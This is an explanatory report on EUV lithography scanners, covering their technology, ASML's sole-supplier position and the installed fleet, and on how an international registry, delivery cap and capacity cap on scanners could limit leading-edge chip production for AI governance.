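# Registering, Monitoring and Capping EUV Lithography Scanners

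## How scanners print chips and why EUV matters

Chip factories, called fabs, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners to print the finest circuitry on silicon wafers. The scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The most advanced processors and memory chips, including those that train and run AI models, depend on these machines. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes them, and only a few hundred are in use, which makes them a candidate for international control. Governments could agree to list every scanner, check where each one is and how its holder uses it, and limit deliveries of new ones, to cap the world's capacity to make leading-edge chips (roughly the 5-nanometre class and finer). Such a cap would hold only if inspectors can count the scanners and check their use, if the number of scanners limits how many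 chips fabs can make, and if chipmakers have no substitute.

### From wafer to circuit

A chip begins as a small patch of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The fab builds transistors and wiring on the wafer in layers, and lithography draws the pattern of each layer. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, compares it to developing a photograph. The fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. In a step called exposure, a scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the wafer from a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at a larger size. Developing the photoresist removes either the parts the light reached or the parts it missed, and other machines then etch the uncovered surface or deposit material on it. Finally, the fab strips off the remaining photoresist and starts on the next layer.

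Lithography adds no material to the wafer, but it makes up about 30 per cent of the cost of an advanced logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory), according to Patel, the head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

One exposure covers only a small rectangle, at most 26 by 33 millimetres on ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. The scanner prints one copy of the pattern, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next, until it has printed the pattern in almost 100 places. Covering the whole wafer for one layer is called a wafer pass, and it is the most convenient unit for measuring a scanner's output.

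The layers also have to line up. In Patel's example, a layer of holes must sit on a layer of parallel metal lines, and another set of lines running crosswise must then meet the holes. Dozens of etching, coating and cleaning steps may come between two exposures. Overlay is how accurately one layer lands on another. Patel puts the permissible error between layers at around 3 nanometres, so each moving part of the scanner has to be considerably more accurate than that. Van Gerven reports an overlay of 0.9 nanometres for the NXE:3800E, ASML's current standard model, compared with 1.1 for the model before it.

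### Inside an EUV scanner

Making the light is the hardest part. No industrial laser emits at 13.5 nanometres with enough power, so the source makes the light from tin. A generator shoots molten droplets, each about 30 micrometres wide, through a vacuum vessel at 70 metres per second. ASML gives the rate as 50,000 droplets a second, which puts them about 1.4 millimetres apart. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet in flight, and a much stronger pulse then turns the flattened tin into plasma, a gas of charged particles, at about 500,000 kelvin.

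Tin is the right metal because its atoms emit strongly around 13.5 nanometres once they have lost 8 to 14 electrons, as Polek, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*. The flattening pulse helps because a thin, spread-out target absorbs the laser's energy better and reabsorbs less of the light it emits. In the paper's laboratory test, which used tin foil and a different type of laser from the one in ASML's machines, firing at a pre-expanded plume instead of bare foil raised the useful emission by up to 35 per cent.

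The plasma emits light in all directions. *Light sources for EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, 2017) describes a layout in which the laser hits the tin at one focus of an ellipsoidal mirror, called the collector. The mirror gathers the light and sends it towards a second focus, where the beam enters the rest of the scanner. Tin debris would soon spoil the collector, so a flow of hydrogen and oxygen turns stray tin into gas and carries it away. With this protection, a source typically runs for well over a year before the collector needs replacing, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

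Very little of the laser's energy ends up as EUV light. The laser reaches up to 40 kilowatts, according to heise's *EUV Lithography*, while Patel puts the EUV light from the source at about 500 watts, a little over 1 per cent of the laser's power.

More light is lost on the way to the wafer. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so EUV scanners send the beam through a near-vacuum and use mirrors where older machines use lenses. Each mirror has over 100 thin layers and is so smooth that, if it were the size of Germany, its tallest mountain would be 1 millimetre high, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. Even so, the molybdenum-silicon mirrors reflect only about 68 to 70 per cent of the light, according to Polek and colleagues. Ten such reflections in a row would leave 2 to 3 per cent of it. Throughput, the number of wafer passes per hour, therefore depends heavily on the power of the source,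 because a dimmer beam needs longer to expose the same photoresist.

One group of mirrors, the illuminator, shapes the beam and directs it onto the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern on it in light-absorbing material. Another group of mirrors, the projection optics, shrinks the reflected pattern and focuses it on the wafer.

The light falls on only a narrow slit of the mask at a time. To print the whole pattern, the mask stage sweeps the mask through the light while the wafer stage moves the wafer in the opposite direction. This scanning motion is why the machine is called a scanner. Because the pattern on the mask is larger than its image on the wafer, the mask must travel farther and faster. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives accelerations of 5 g for the wafer and 15 g for the mask, with the two synchronised to the nanometre. Sensors measure the wafer's position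 about 20,000 times a second. The wafer stage has two tables, so the machine can measure one wafer while it exposes another.

### What sets the smallest printable feature

Two properties of a scanner determine how fine a pattern it can print: the wavelength of its light, and the numerical aperture (NA) of its optics, which is a measure of how much light they can collect and focus. The relation is the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as

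$$CD = k_1 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. In a dense pattern of parallel lines, it is the width of one line, and the gaps between lines are equally wide. λ is the wavelength. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the design of the mask and the way the light strikes it. Engineers have spent decades lowering k₁, but physical limits keep it from going below 0.25.

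Three types of scanner matter here. Immersion DUV scanners use 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet light and project it through a film of water, which allows an NA above 1. Low-NA EUV scanners are the standard EUV machines, and High-NA EUV scanners are a newer type with larger optics. The table gives the formula's result for each type with k₁ at its floor and at 0.32.

| Scanner | Wavelength (nm) | NA | CD at k₁ = 0.25 (nm) | CD at k₁ = 0.32 (nm) |
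|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 36 | 46 |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 | 13 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6 | 8 |

ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives resolutions of 13 and 8 nanometres for the two EUV types. These match the right-hand column, so a k₁ of about 0.32 is a fair guide to what the scanners do in practice. EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than that of immersion DUV, but the NA of EUV optics is four times lower, so the net gain in resolution is a factor of about 3.5. Even at the physical limit, an immersion scanner prints 36-nanometre features, while an ordinary Low-NA scanner prints 13-nanometre ones. Refining the mask or the photoresist cannot close that gap in a single exposure.

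A fab can print finer patterns by multipatterning, which means building one fine layer from several coarser printing or etching steps. Suppose a layer needs lines 20 nanometres wide with 20-nanometre gaps, a pattern that repeats every 40 nanometres. An immersion scanner can print a repeat no finer than about 72 nanometres in one exposure. The fab therefore prints every other line, at a repeat of 80 nanometres, etches those lines, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in between. Overlay matters even more than usual here, because any misplacement of the later exposure makes one gap wider and its neighbour narrower. Another version coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two narrow walls in place of each line. Immersion scanners can produce chips down to the 7-nanometre node with these methods (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A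 forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*), though the extra steps cost money and spoil some of the chips.

(A "node" is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its name long ago stopped being a measurement: Low-NA scanners that resolve 13 nanometres print the critical layers of 3-nanometre chips.)

Chipmakers have begun to need multipatterning on Low-NA EUV scanners for the finest layers, and a High-NA scanner can replace some of those repeated exposures with one. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*, it prints features 1.7 times smaller in a single exposure, which allows 2.9 times as many transistors in the same area. However, each exposure covers a smaller area. A large chip may therefore have to be printed in separate parts that are joined together, which engineers call stitching, as 박 and 황 (2026) explain in *중은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'*. ASML and its customers plan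 to remove that constraint with masks twice as wide as today's, but not before 2033.

### What EUV prints today

By Patel's figures, a 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which about 20 use EUV. Each finished wafer therefore needs about 20 passes through an EUV scanner, while DUV machines of various kinds print the other 50 or so layers. A fab that has lost its EUV scanners can still print most of the layers of an advanced chip, but it can no longer print the densest ones in a single step.

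Fabs have made logic chips of the 7-nanometre class both with EUV and without it. The Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018, a year before commercial production with EUV began. At 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, EUV is the normal method. Memory makers also use EUV for the leading generations of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. DIGITIMES's *ASML迎來EUV設備擴產潮 高產能機型與High-NA進一步推升平均售價* (2026) finds that EUV is spreading further into high-end DRAM and into high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors. EUV scanners have few buyers, mainly TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron.

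High-NA is at an earlier stage. Intel uses it to print some layers of its 18A process for some of its laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel has qualified those layers on both High-NA and Low-NA scanners, with matching yields (the share of chips that work), so either type can print them. An agreement that covered only one type would therefore leave a gap. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to use High-NA for DRAM from 2028, and TSMC plans to adopt it in volume production from 2030.

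### Why only ASML makes them

VerWey traces EUV lithography to the 1980s, when Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the idea of printing circuits with soft X-rays to an audience that "seemed unwilling to believe" his images were real. American reviewers rejected a similar proposal from Bell Laboratories in 1986, but the US national laboratories still took up the idea. Intel committed $200 million to it in 1992, and Nikon and Hitachi worked on it in Japan, but only ASML, which did not invent the technique, turned it into a product.

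That took more than €6 billion of research spending over 17 years, by ASML's count. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, and Low and colleagues date commercial chip production with them to 2019. The work done in those 13 years is probably the better explanation for the monopoly. ASML had to turn a machine that could print a pattern into one that fabs could run day and night, and it needed chipmakers willing to help test it. A competitor starting now would have to go through much of the same process while competing with a supplier whose machines already work.

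A competitor would also need its own suppliers. VerWey reports that ASML makes only about 15 per cent of an EUV scanner in-house. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors and has supplied the optics for all ASML's lithography systems since the late 1980s. Another German firm, TRUMPF, makes the carbon dioxide laser that fires at the tin. The source comes from Cymer of San Diego, which ASML bought to speed up the source's development, and the Dutch company VDL makes the source vessel and wafer-handling equipment. ASML's plant in Wilton, Connecticut, contributes precision mechanical and optical modules. VerWey gives 5,000 suppliers for an EUV tool, but ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 for the entire company, so the number for EUV alone is presumably lower.

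The finished machine weighs about 180 tonnes and contains some 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables and two kilometres of hosing. It travels in 40 containers, which fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML assembles and tests each scanner in the Netherlands, takes it apart for shipping, then rebuilds and retests it at the customer's fab. Patel says this process takes many months.

According to Patel, the early EUV scanners cost about $150 million, and one now costs $300 million to $400 million. A High-NA model can cost as much as $400 million, according to 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026). The standard models may also become more expensive. *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) describes increases that could cost TSMC billions of dollars.

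## What an agreement on EUV scanners would require

The agreement would have to define what it controls. The natural choice is the complete machine, Low-NA or High-NA, from the day ASML ships it until its holder destroys it in front of witnesses. If only running machines counted, a fab could keep uncounted ones crated in a warehouse or switched off as spare capacity. The scanner registry would therefore record each machine's identity, location and holder, and whether it is in transit, working, idle or scrapped.

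"Controlling EUV" can mean a registry, which by itself limits nothing, a delivery cap, which limits how many new scanners ASML ships, or a capacity cap, which limits the wafer passes that all scanners together perform. People sometimes also use the term for a limit on AI chips, which is a separate measure.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

A chipmaker's yearly output of AI chips made with EUV is roughly

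$$A = N \cdot P \cdot \frac{1}{L} \cdot s \cdot d$$

N is the number of scanners and P is the number of wafer passes each one performs in a year. L is the number of EUV passes a finished wafer needs, s is the share of wafers that carry AI chips, and d is the number of working AI chips on each of those wafers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives rough values. A scanner that handles 160 wafers an hour and runs 84 per cent of the time performs about 1.2 million passes a year, enough for about 59,000 wafers at 20 passes each.

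A registry records how many EUV scanners a chipmaker has but doesn't limit the number. A company with ten scanners could order ten more, register them on time and double its output while complying fully. A cap on deliveries would prevent this. A registry is still worth having, because nobody can enforce a limit on scanners without knowing how many there are.

A delivery cap limits the number of new scanners but not the throughput of each one. If an upgrade raises throughput by a quarter, ten scanners do the work of twelve and a half without ASML shipping a new one. The chipmaker would comply with the delivery cap but could exceed a cap on capacity. Upgrades of this kind are already reported for older machines. *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers are upgrading old ASML machines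 to produce 7-nanometre chips. A delivery cap on EUV scanners would leave the same option open unless it also covered parts and upgrades. Even a cap of zero would leave the installed scanners running, which weakens the threat in *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if*, a forum post which points out that the EU could halt exports of EUV scanners.

A capacity cap limits N times P, added up over all scanners. For the ten scanners, that would be about 12 million passes a year. The chipmaker could stay within the cap and still defeat a limit on AI chips by giving AI processors the wafers it now uses for phone processors. If a tenth of its wafers carry AI chips today, it could make up to ten times as many without extra passes. It could also lower L by printing four of the 20 EUV layers with multipatterning on immersion DUV scanners, which would let the same number of passes produce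 25 per cent more wafers. Chipmakers already have a commercial reason to do this. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* cites a report that TSMC planned to use fewer EUV layers in its 3-nanometre process to save money.

A limit on AI chips restricts only a chipmaker's production of those chips. The chipmaker could obey it while buying 20 more scanners to print phone processors, which would break a capacity cap. If its government later left the agreement, the company could switch this large fleet of scanners to making AI chips. Some proposals restrict who receives AI chips but not how many fabs make. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to states that fail to meet an international agency's safeguards.

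A company can also make AI chips without any EUV scanners, and so without breaking any rule about them. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, are acquiring immersion DUV scanners and repurposing them to make AI chips. Huawei's production is still only a fraction of the US-led supply chain's.

An agreement to limit the world's leading-edge chipmaking capacity would need at least a registry, a delivery cap and some check on wafer passes. It might also need a separate limit on AI chips, depending on whether its members cared about all advanced chips or only about AI.

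### What researchers have proposed for chipmaking machines

In the literature on AI treaties, chipmaking machines usually appear as a means of keeping track of chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement under which states report the location, specifications and identifiers of cutting-edge AI chips and "of the machines that make them". He then works through the ways a state could cheat:

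- A fab could declare its machines but under-report what they produce. Inspectors could put instruments on the machines or their power supply, check the fab's purchases of materials, and monitor what leaves the site.
- A fab could hide extra machines on a declared site. Inspectors could search for them, compare the building with its declared design to find secret rooms, and watch for deliveries of machines or components.
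- A state could build a secret fab. Other states could look for it with satellites and in suppliers' sales records, then demand an inspection of any suspect site.
- A holder could report a machine as scrapped and keep it. Inspectors or cameras could watch the destruction.

Most of these methods come from nuclear inspection. Baker offers the scheme as evidence that such checks are possible and says it is not a policy suggestion.

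Counting machines also gives inspectors a rough idea of output. Wasil, Reed and colleagues point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that an inspector who finds an EUV scanner knows what kind of chips the site can make. Inspectors can then use the number of lithography machines, or even the floor area, to set an upper bound on how many it can make. This bound is loose because it assumes that every scanner runs at full speed on AI chips. It also fails if the fab hides some of its capacity, which is the evasion method that Wasil and colleagues list.

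In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that the main companies in the chip supply chain register their production sites, and that inspectors check that each fab has the capacity its owner claims. This is manageable because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They think tracking critical equipment such as EUV scanners would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. They worry most that other ways of making chips could become viable, particularly if a state had highly capable AI systems to help develop them.

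The most detailed legal text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. Article VI deals with chip production, and the accompanying notes name EUV scanners among the inputs to monitor. Members can normally expect approval to sell AI chips to each other, but selling equipment for making AI chips requires the consensus of an Executive Council. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block a sale. Sales to non-members face a presumption of denial. To justify the stricter rule for equipment, Scher and colleagues reasonably point out that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a machine can make chips for many more, and that a country might join, build up a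 supply chain and then withdraw.

Two parts of the article are poorly suited to scanners. Paragraph 7 lets the Council limit the yearly production of AI chips to prevent a build-up of "excess chip production capacity". A limit on the machines would serve that purpose better, because a country could stay within an output limit while accumulating scanners and using them for other chips or leaving them idle. The draft also leaves sales of equipment for non-AI chips unrestricted between members, although the same EUV scanner can print both kinds. A fab could perhaps buy a scanner for phone processors without the Council's approval and switch it to AI chips later. The annex that defines the equipment would have to close this gap.

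Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Only two of the eight include export controls on fab equipment, and only those two cap chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten think controls on fabs would work today, because nobody could build a covert fab complex enough to make frontier AI chips. If dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, a smaller and simpler fab would be enough, and these controls would weaken. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest strengthening the controls by tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, but they do not describe how to do this.

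*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates restrictions on equipment such as EUV scanners as "medium" in technological readiness, meaning that they need significant further work. It gives the same rating to fab inspections, which could, for example, enforce a maximum number of chips, and rates verifiable fab shutdowns as "high". A cap is harder to verify than a ban because it is easier to see that a fab has stopped than to check that it is working within a limit.

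None of these works is a developed treaty on scanners, and none says how many scanners the world should have. Each also leaves other parts open:

| Proposal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Baker | Which types of equipment states must declare |
| Wasil and colleagues | How to turn a count of machines into a reliable figure for output |
| Scher and Thiergart | How to hold a country to shared export controls if it decides to break them |
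| Scher and colleagues | The list of equipment, the monitoring methods, and how to divide new machines |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | How members would check each other, and what follows a violation |

Barten has also proposed, with Kritika Maheshwari, that ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that meet democratic and safety standards. Van Gerven (2026) rejects this idea in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, arguing that only international agreements can work.

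### The premises of a scanner cap

The argument for a cap depends on seven premises.

1. Leading-edge chips need EUV. If fabs could make the same chips at a similar cost without it, a cap would change their choice of tools and leave their output much the same.

2. The parties know of every existing scanner. If they do not, they will set the cap from a false starting point, and the owner of a missing machine can use it freely. This premise is already in dispute: the US government suspects that an EUV scanner has reached China, which ASML calls impossible, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026).

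3. Inspectors can check how holders use their scanners. Without such checks, a capacity cap is only a promise, and the parties have to fall back on counting machines.

4. The number of scanners bounds the output of chips. If upgrades keep raising throughput, or fabs find ways to use fewer EUV passes per wafer, the same number of scanners will yield more chips each year. The parties would then have to keep lowering the cap just to hold output steady.

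5. Substitutes stay small. Immersion DUV scanners and lithography tools from other makers could add capacity that the cap does not cover, and the states that had stayed outside the agreement would probably gain most. The cap itself puts pressure on this premise, since scarce EUV capacity makes every alternative more profitable. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, which might slow the substitutes down.

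6. The parties would find a secret scanner. If they doubted this, each would have to allow for the possibility that a rival had one. The agreement could then fall apart even if nobody had cheated.

7. States can agree on shares. A cap turns each new scanner into something that one country gets and another does not. If the parties cannot settle who gets them, there will be no agreement, or only one among countries that already have enough.

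Some of these premises would do more damage than others if they failed. The second, third and sixth can be slightly wrong without ruining the agreement. One missing scanner among a few hundred is well under 1 per cent of the installed base. But that scanner would matter far more to a country that had no others, because it could process about 59,000 wafers a year, even at the older throughput figures, if the country could keep it running. The fourth and fifth are more likely to fail gradually, which would give the parties time to adjust the cap if they had agreed beforehand on how to do so. The seventh allows less room for error, because the parties would have nothing to enforce if they could not agree on shares.

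### Why control machines, and why it may not be enough

The best reason for controlling scanners is that they are few, large and slow to build. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million, against a few hundred EUV scanners. A scanner is also far harder to move unnoticed than an AI chip, which fits in a suitcase. Buyers have long had to wait for one. *The Chip Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual Use Concerns*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reported about two years' worth of back orders when only several dozen scanners existed. A country that left the agreement could divert its AI chips to a forbidden use within days, but it could not quickly add scanners, so the other parties would have time to respond.

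Control could also start soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes controls on chipmaking equipment and fabs as the most upstream point of enforcement, and classifies monitoring and equipment restrictions as "currently deployable". That description fits export controls, which governments already apply, but overstates how ready a capacity cap is, because a cap would also require governments to let inspectors check how their own companies use the machines.

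However, a cap on scanners would be a poorly targeted way to limit AI, because it would restrict the supply of processors for phones and laptops as well as for data centres. AI companies can pay high prices for chips, so a shortage might well push other buyers out first. The cap could then cause considerable harm elsewhere before it reduced the supply of AI chips at all.

A cap on scanners also wouldn't affect the chips that fabs have already made, all of which would keep working. Of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. The number of chips in use would probably keep rising for some time, because a cap limits only yearly production. Suppose that AI chips last four years and that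 the past year's production makes up half of all those in use. If fabs then made the same number every year, the number in use would double before levelling off.

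## How many EUV scanners exist and who has them

In June 2026, 314 EUV scanners were operating worldwide and ASML's customers had retired another 26. Both figures come from an internal ASML presentation titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China", which the company circulated during its dispute with the US government over a suspected missing machine. Bloomberg reported on the presentation, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* repeats the numbers. It quotes an ASML spokesperson who denies that any EUV machine went to China but gives no totals. The public count comes from press accounts of one document, produced by a company with a strong interest in showing that no scanner is missing.

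It is still the best count anyone has, because ASML built all the machines and helped install them. *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running. The article, from 2 December, still gives the totals as 314 and 26. Those figures were about six months old by then, and ASML had probably shipped 30 or more scanners since.

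### Checking the total against ASML's sales

ASML reports how many EUV scanners it sells each year, which gives a partial check on the total.

| Year | Low-NA | High-NA | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | Sales booked |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | Sales booked |
| 2026 | about 65 | 3 by the end of June | Low-NA: planned shipments; High-NA: sales booked |
| 2027 | about 85 | no figure | Planned capacity |
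| 2028 | about 110 | no figure | Capacity under study in July 2026 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*. For 2026, Futu reports that ASML booked two High-NA machines in the first quarter, and StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* reports one more in the second. ASML (2026) announced in July that it would raise its Low-NA capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, estimates that capacity would then be 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

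The operating and retired scanners total 340. ASML booked 92 in 2024 and 2025 combined, and probably between 25 and 35 in the first half of 2026, since it expected a stronger second half. That leaves roughly 220 from before 2024. Negotiators could compare that figure with the unit counts in ASML's older annual reports. The two numbers would probably not match exactly, and the parties would need to know why, because ten unexplained scanners could process around 590,000 wafers a year at the rate used earlier.

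Timing would explain some of the difference. ASML may ship a scanner in one year and book the sale in the next, once the customer has accepted the rebuilt machine. In the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Fouquet says the roughly 65 shipments planned for 2026 are more than 50 per cent above the previous year. That implies at most 43 shipments in 2025, when ASML booked 44 Low-NA sales. The discrepancy is tiny and could come from rounding, but whoever runs a registry would have to account for even one machine.

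Whether a scanner has been installed probably matters more to the count. ASML booked nine High-NA sales between the start of 2024 and June 2026. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) reports that ten of these systems were operating at four customers in September and that three more were being shipped or installed. The High-NA count could therefore be ten or thirteen, depending on whether it includes machines that are not yet running.

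The same ambiguity affects many more Low-NA scanners. If a scanner takes six months to go from ASML's factory to operation, then at 65 deliveries a year about 32 would be in transit or under installation at any moment, a tenth of the operating fleet. At 110 deliveries a year, there would be 55. It is unclear from the press accounts of the presentation whether "operating" includes any of them.

Adding up ASML's yearly EUV sales could overcount the scanners, because any used scanner that ASML resold would be counted twice. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new and 27 used lithography systems of all types in 2025. Its 48 EUV and 279 DUV sales also add up to 327, so together those two figures include the used machines. ASML does not break down the 27 by type, and perhaps none was an EUV scanner.

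Other scanners may never have appeared in the sales figures. ASML needs its own machines for development, and it does not sell those. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought an EUV scanner that, according to Tom's Hardware, is still in the Netherlands. Unless somebody is running it there, it is neither operating nor retired, so the 340 probably leaves it out.

The number of EUV scanners in service will soon be much higher. Adding 35 more deliveries in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 to the estimated 314 in service in mid-2026 gives a total of about 540, before retirements. ASML is unlikely to lack buyers. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company wants to expand by more than 30 per cent in 2028, and that some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Retirements would offset little of this growth, because only 26 of the 340 scanners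 delivered so far have left service. If governments spent two and a half years negotiating a cap without freezing deliveries, the fleet would grow by more than 70 per cent in the meantime.

### Holders and countries

No public list shows how many of the 314 scanners each holder has. Five big chipmakers buy most of them, and other holders include imec, a Belgian research institute, and Rapidus, a Japanese company that is setting up 2-nanometre production. TSMC claimed in 2020 to have about half of the EUV scanners then installed. That share is too old to use, since ASML has booked more than a third of its EUV sales since the start of 2024. TSMC probably still has the largest fleet, but it has not published a recent share.

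Sales by region offer some newer evidence, though they cover every type of machine that ASML sells. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* gives the regional shares for the first quarter of 2026, and puts EUV at 66 per cent of system sales by value and other machines at 34 per cent. If no EUV scanners went to China, its 19 per cent share was all other machines, which leaves 15 percentage points of non-EUV sales for the rest of the world. South Korea's share of system sales was 45 per cent, so at least 30 points of that must have been EUV. It therefore accounted for between 45 per cent of EUV sales by value, if it bought all 15 points of other machines, and 68 per cent, if it bought only EUV. The same reasoning gives limits for Taiwan and the United States.

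| Region | Share of all system sales (disclosed) | Share of EUV sales (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 45% | 45–68% |
| Taiwan | 23% | 12–35% |
| China | 19% | none |
| United States | 12% | 0–18% |

South Korea, home to Samsung and SK Hynix, was thus the largest buyer of EUV scanners that quarter. TSMC bought at most 53 per cent, and only if it took every scanner that went to Taiwan or the United States, where Intel also uses them. These limits are a poor guide to the whole fleet. ASML sells perhaps 15 EUV machines a quarter, so one large order can change the shares considerably. It also measures the shares in euros, which gives extra weight to the expensive High-NA models.

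High-NA machines are easier to trace because there are few of them. ASML says the ones Intel uses for production are in Oregon. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that Samsung received its first EXE:5200B, a High-NA model, in October 2025 and expected another in the first half of 2026, and that imec has secured an EXE:5200. Huang's count of ten machines at four customers is the closest thing to a public census by holder, but it doesn't include the number at each customer.

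Regional sales figures can also omit a scanner. In September 2026, DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* quoted ASML as saying it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe that year. If imec's scanner arrived in 2026, Europe gained a High-NA machine in a year when its share of sales was zero. ASML might have booked the sale in a different year, or supplied the machine under a research partnership without selling it.

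A scanner may also be in a different country from the one where its holder is based. TSMC has fabs in Arizona, and Samsung has one in Texas. An agreement that set national quotas would have to settle whether a TSMC scanner in Arizona counted towards Taiwan's quota or the United States'. Counting scanners by location is more practical, because the host government can admit inspectors and could seize the machine.

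### What counts as one scanner

ASML should open a scanner's registry entry when the complete machine first passes its factory tests. If ASML waited until shipment, the registry would include machines still in crates but miss any that a customer had paid for and ASML had not shipped, such as SMIC's. A delivery cap could still count scanners from the day they ship.

The rule that a scanner stays on the list until its destruction is witnessed matters most for retired machines. A "retired" scanner may have been scrapped, stored intact in a warehouse, or kept by a fab for spare parts. These cases are very different for a cap, and the public figure of 26 retired scanners does not separate them. If half of the 26 were intact and repairable, there would be a reserve of 13 scanners outside the operating count.

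Machines stripped for parts are harder to classify. If a fab takes the light source from one scanner and the wafer stage from another to keep a third running, it has one working scanner and two incomplete ones that it could later complete with new parts. The registry needs a rule for when an incomplete machine stops counting as a scanner, and the simplest is to tie each scanner's identity to its projection optics. No scanner can print without them, and only Zeiss makes them. A machine without its light source but with its optics would still count as one scanner. If the fab moved the optics into another frame, the registry entry would move with them.

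This rule would require a separate entry for each spare set of optics, because somebody could build a scanner around it. When a repair or upgrade replaced a scanner's optics, the count would rise by one unless the old set was returned to Zeiss or destroyed in front of witnesses. The extra work seems justified, because the optics would be the hardest part of a secret scanner to get elsewhere.

The count should also include development scanners at ASML, with ASML as the holder, because they can expose wafers and ASML could later refurbish and sell one. A separate status would let the parties exempt a few of them from a capacity cap while still knowing where they are. The same status would suit the machines at imec.

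A scanner that ASML rebuilds to a newer model is still one scanner, so the registry should keep its number and change its model. In 2025, ASML carried out what it calls a "significant number" of upgrades to its current NXE:3800E model at customers' sites, which moved a substantial part of its EUV revenue from system sales to servicing and upgrades. Estimating the number of scanners from EUV system revenue would therefore give too low a figure.

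A spare light source cannot print anything by itself, so it is not a scanner. The registry should still record its serial number and location, because sources and their parts wear out and someone with an undeclared scanner would need replacements.

### What a registry entry would record

The parties to a cap would need a registry entry for each scanner, with enough detail for an inspector to find the machine and confirm that it was the right one. A total alone would be a poor basis for the cap because errors can cancel out. If the registry left out one scanner and listed another twice, the total would still be correct.

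| Information in the entry | Error or evasion it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers of the projection optics, frame, light source and stages | Building an extra scanner from the parts of registered ones |
| Model, and the date of each upgrade | Counting a rebuilt scanner as new, or missing its extra capacity |
| Owner and operator | Hiding control of a scanner behind a lease or a subsidiary |
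| Country, site, building and position on the factory floor | Showing inspectors the same scanner at two sites |
| Status, and the date it began | Losing track of scanners in transit, in storage or in retirement |
| Earlier holders and locations | Counting a resold scanner twice |
| Who last confirmed the entry, when and how | Relying on information that is out of date |

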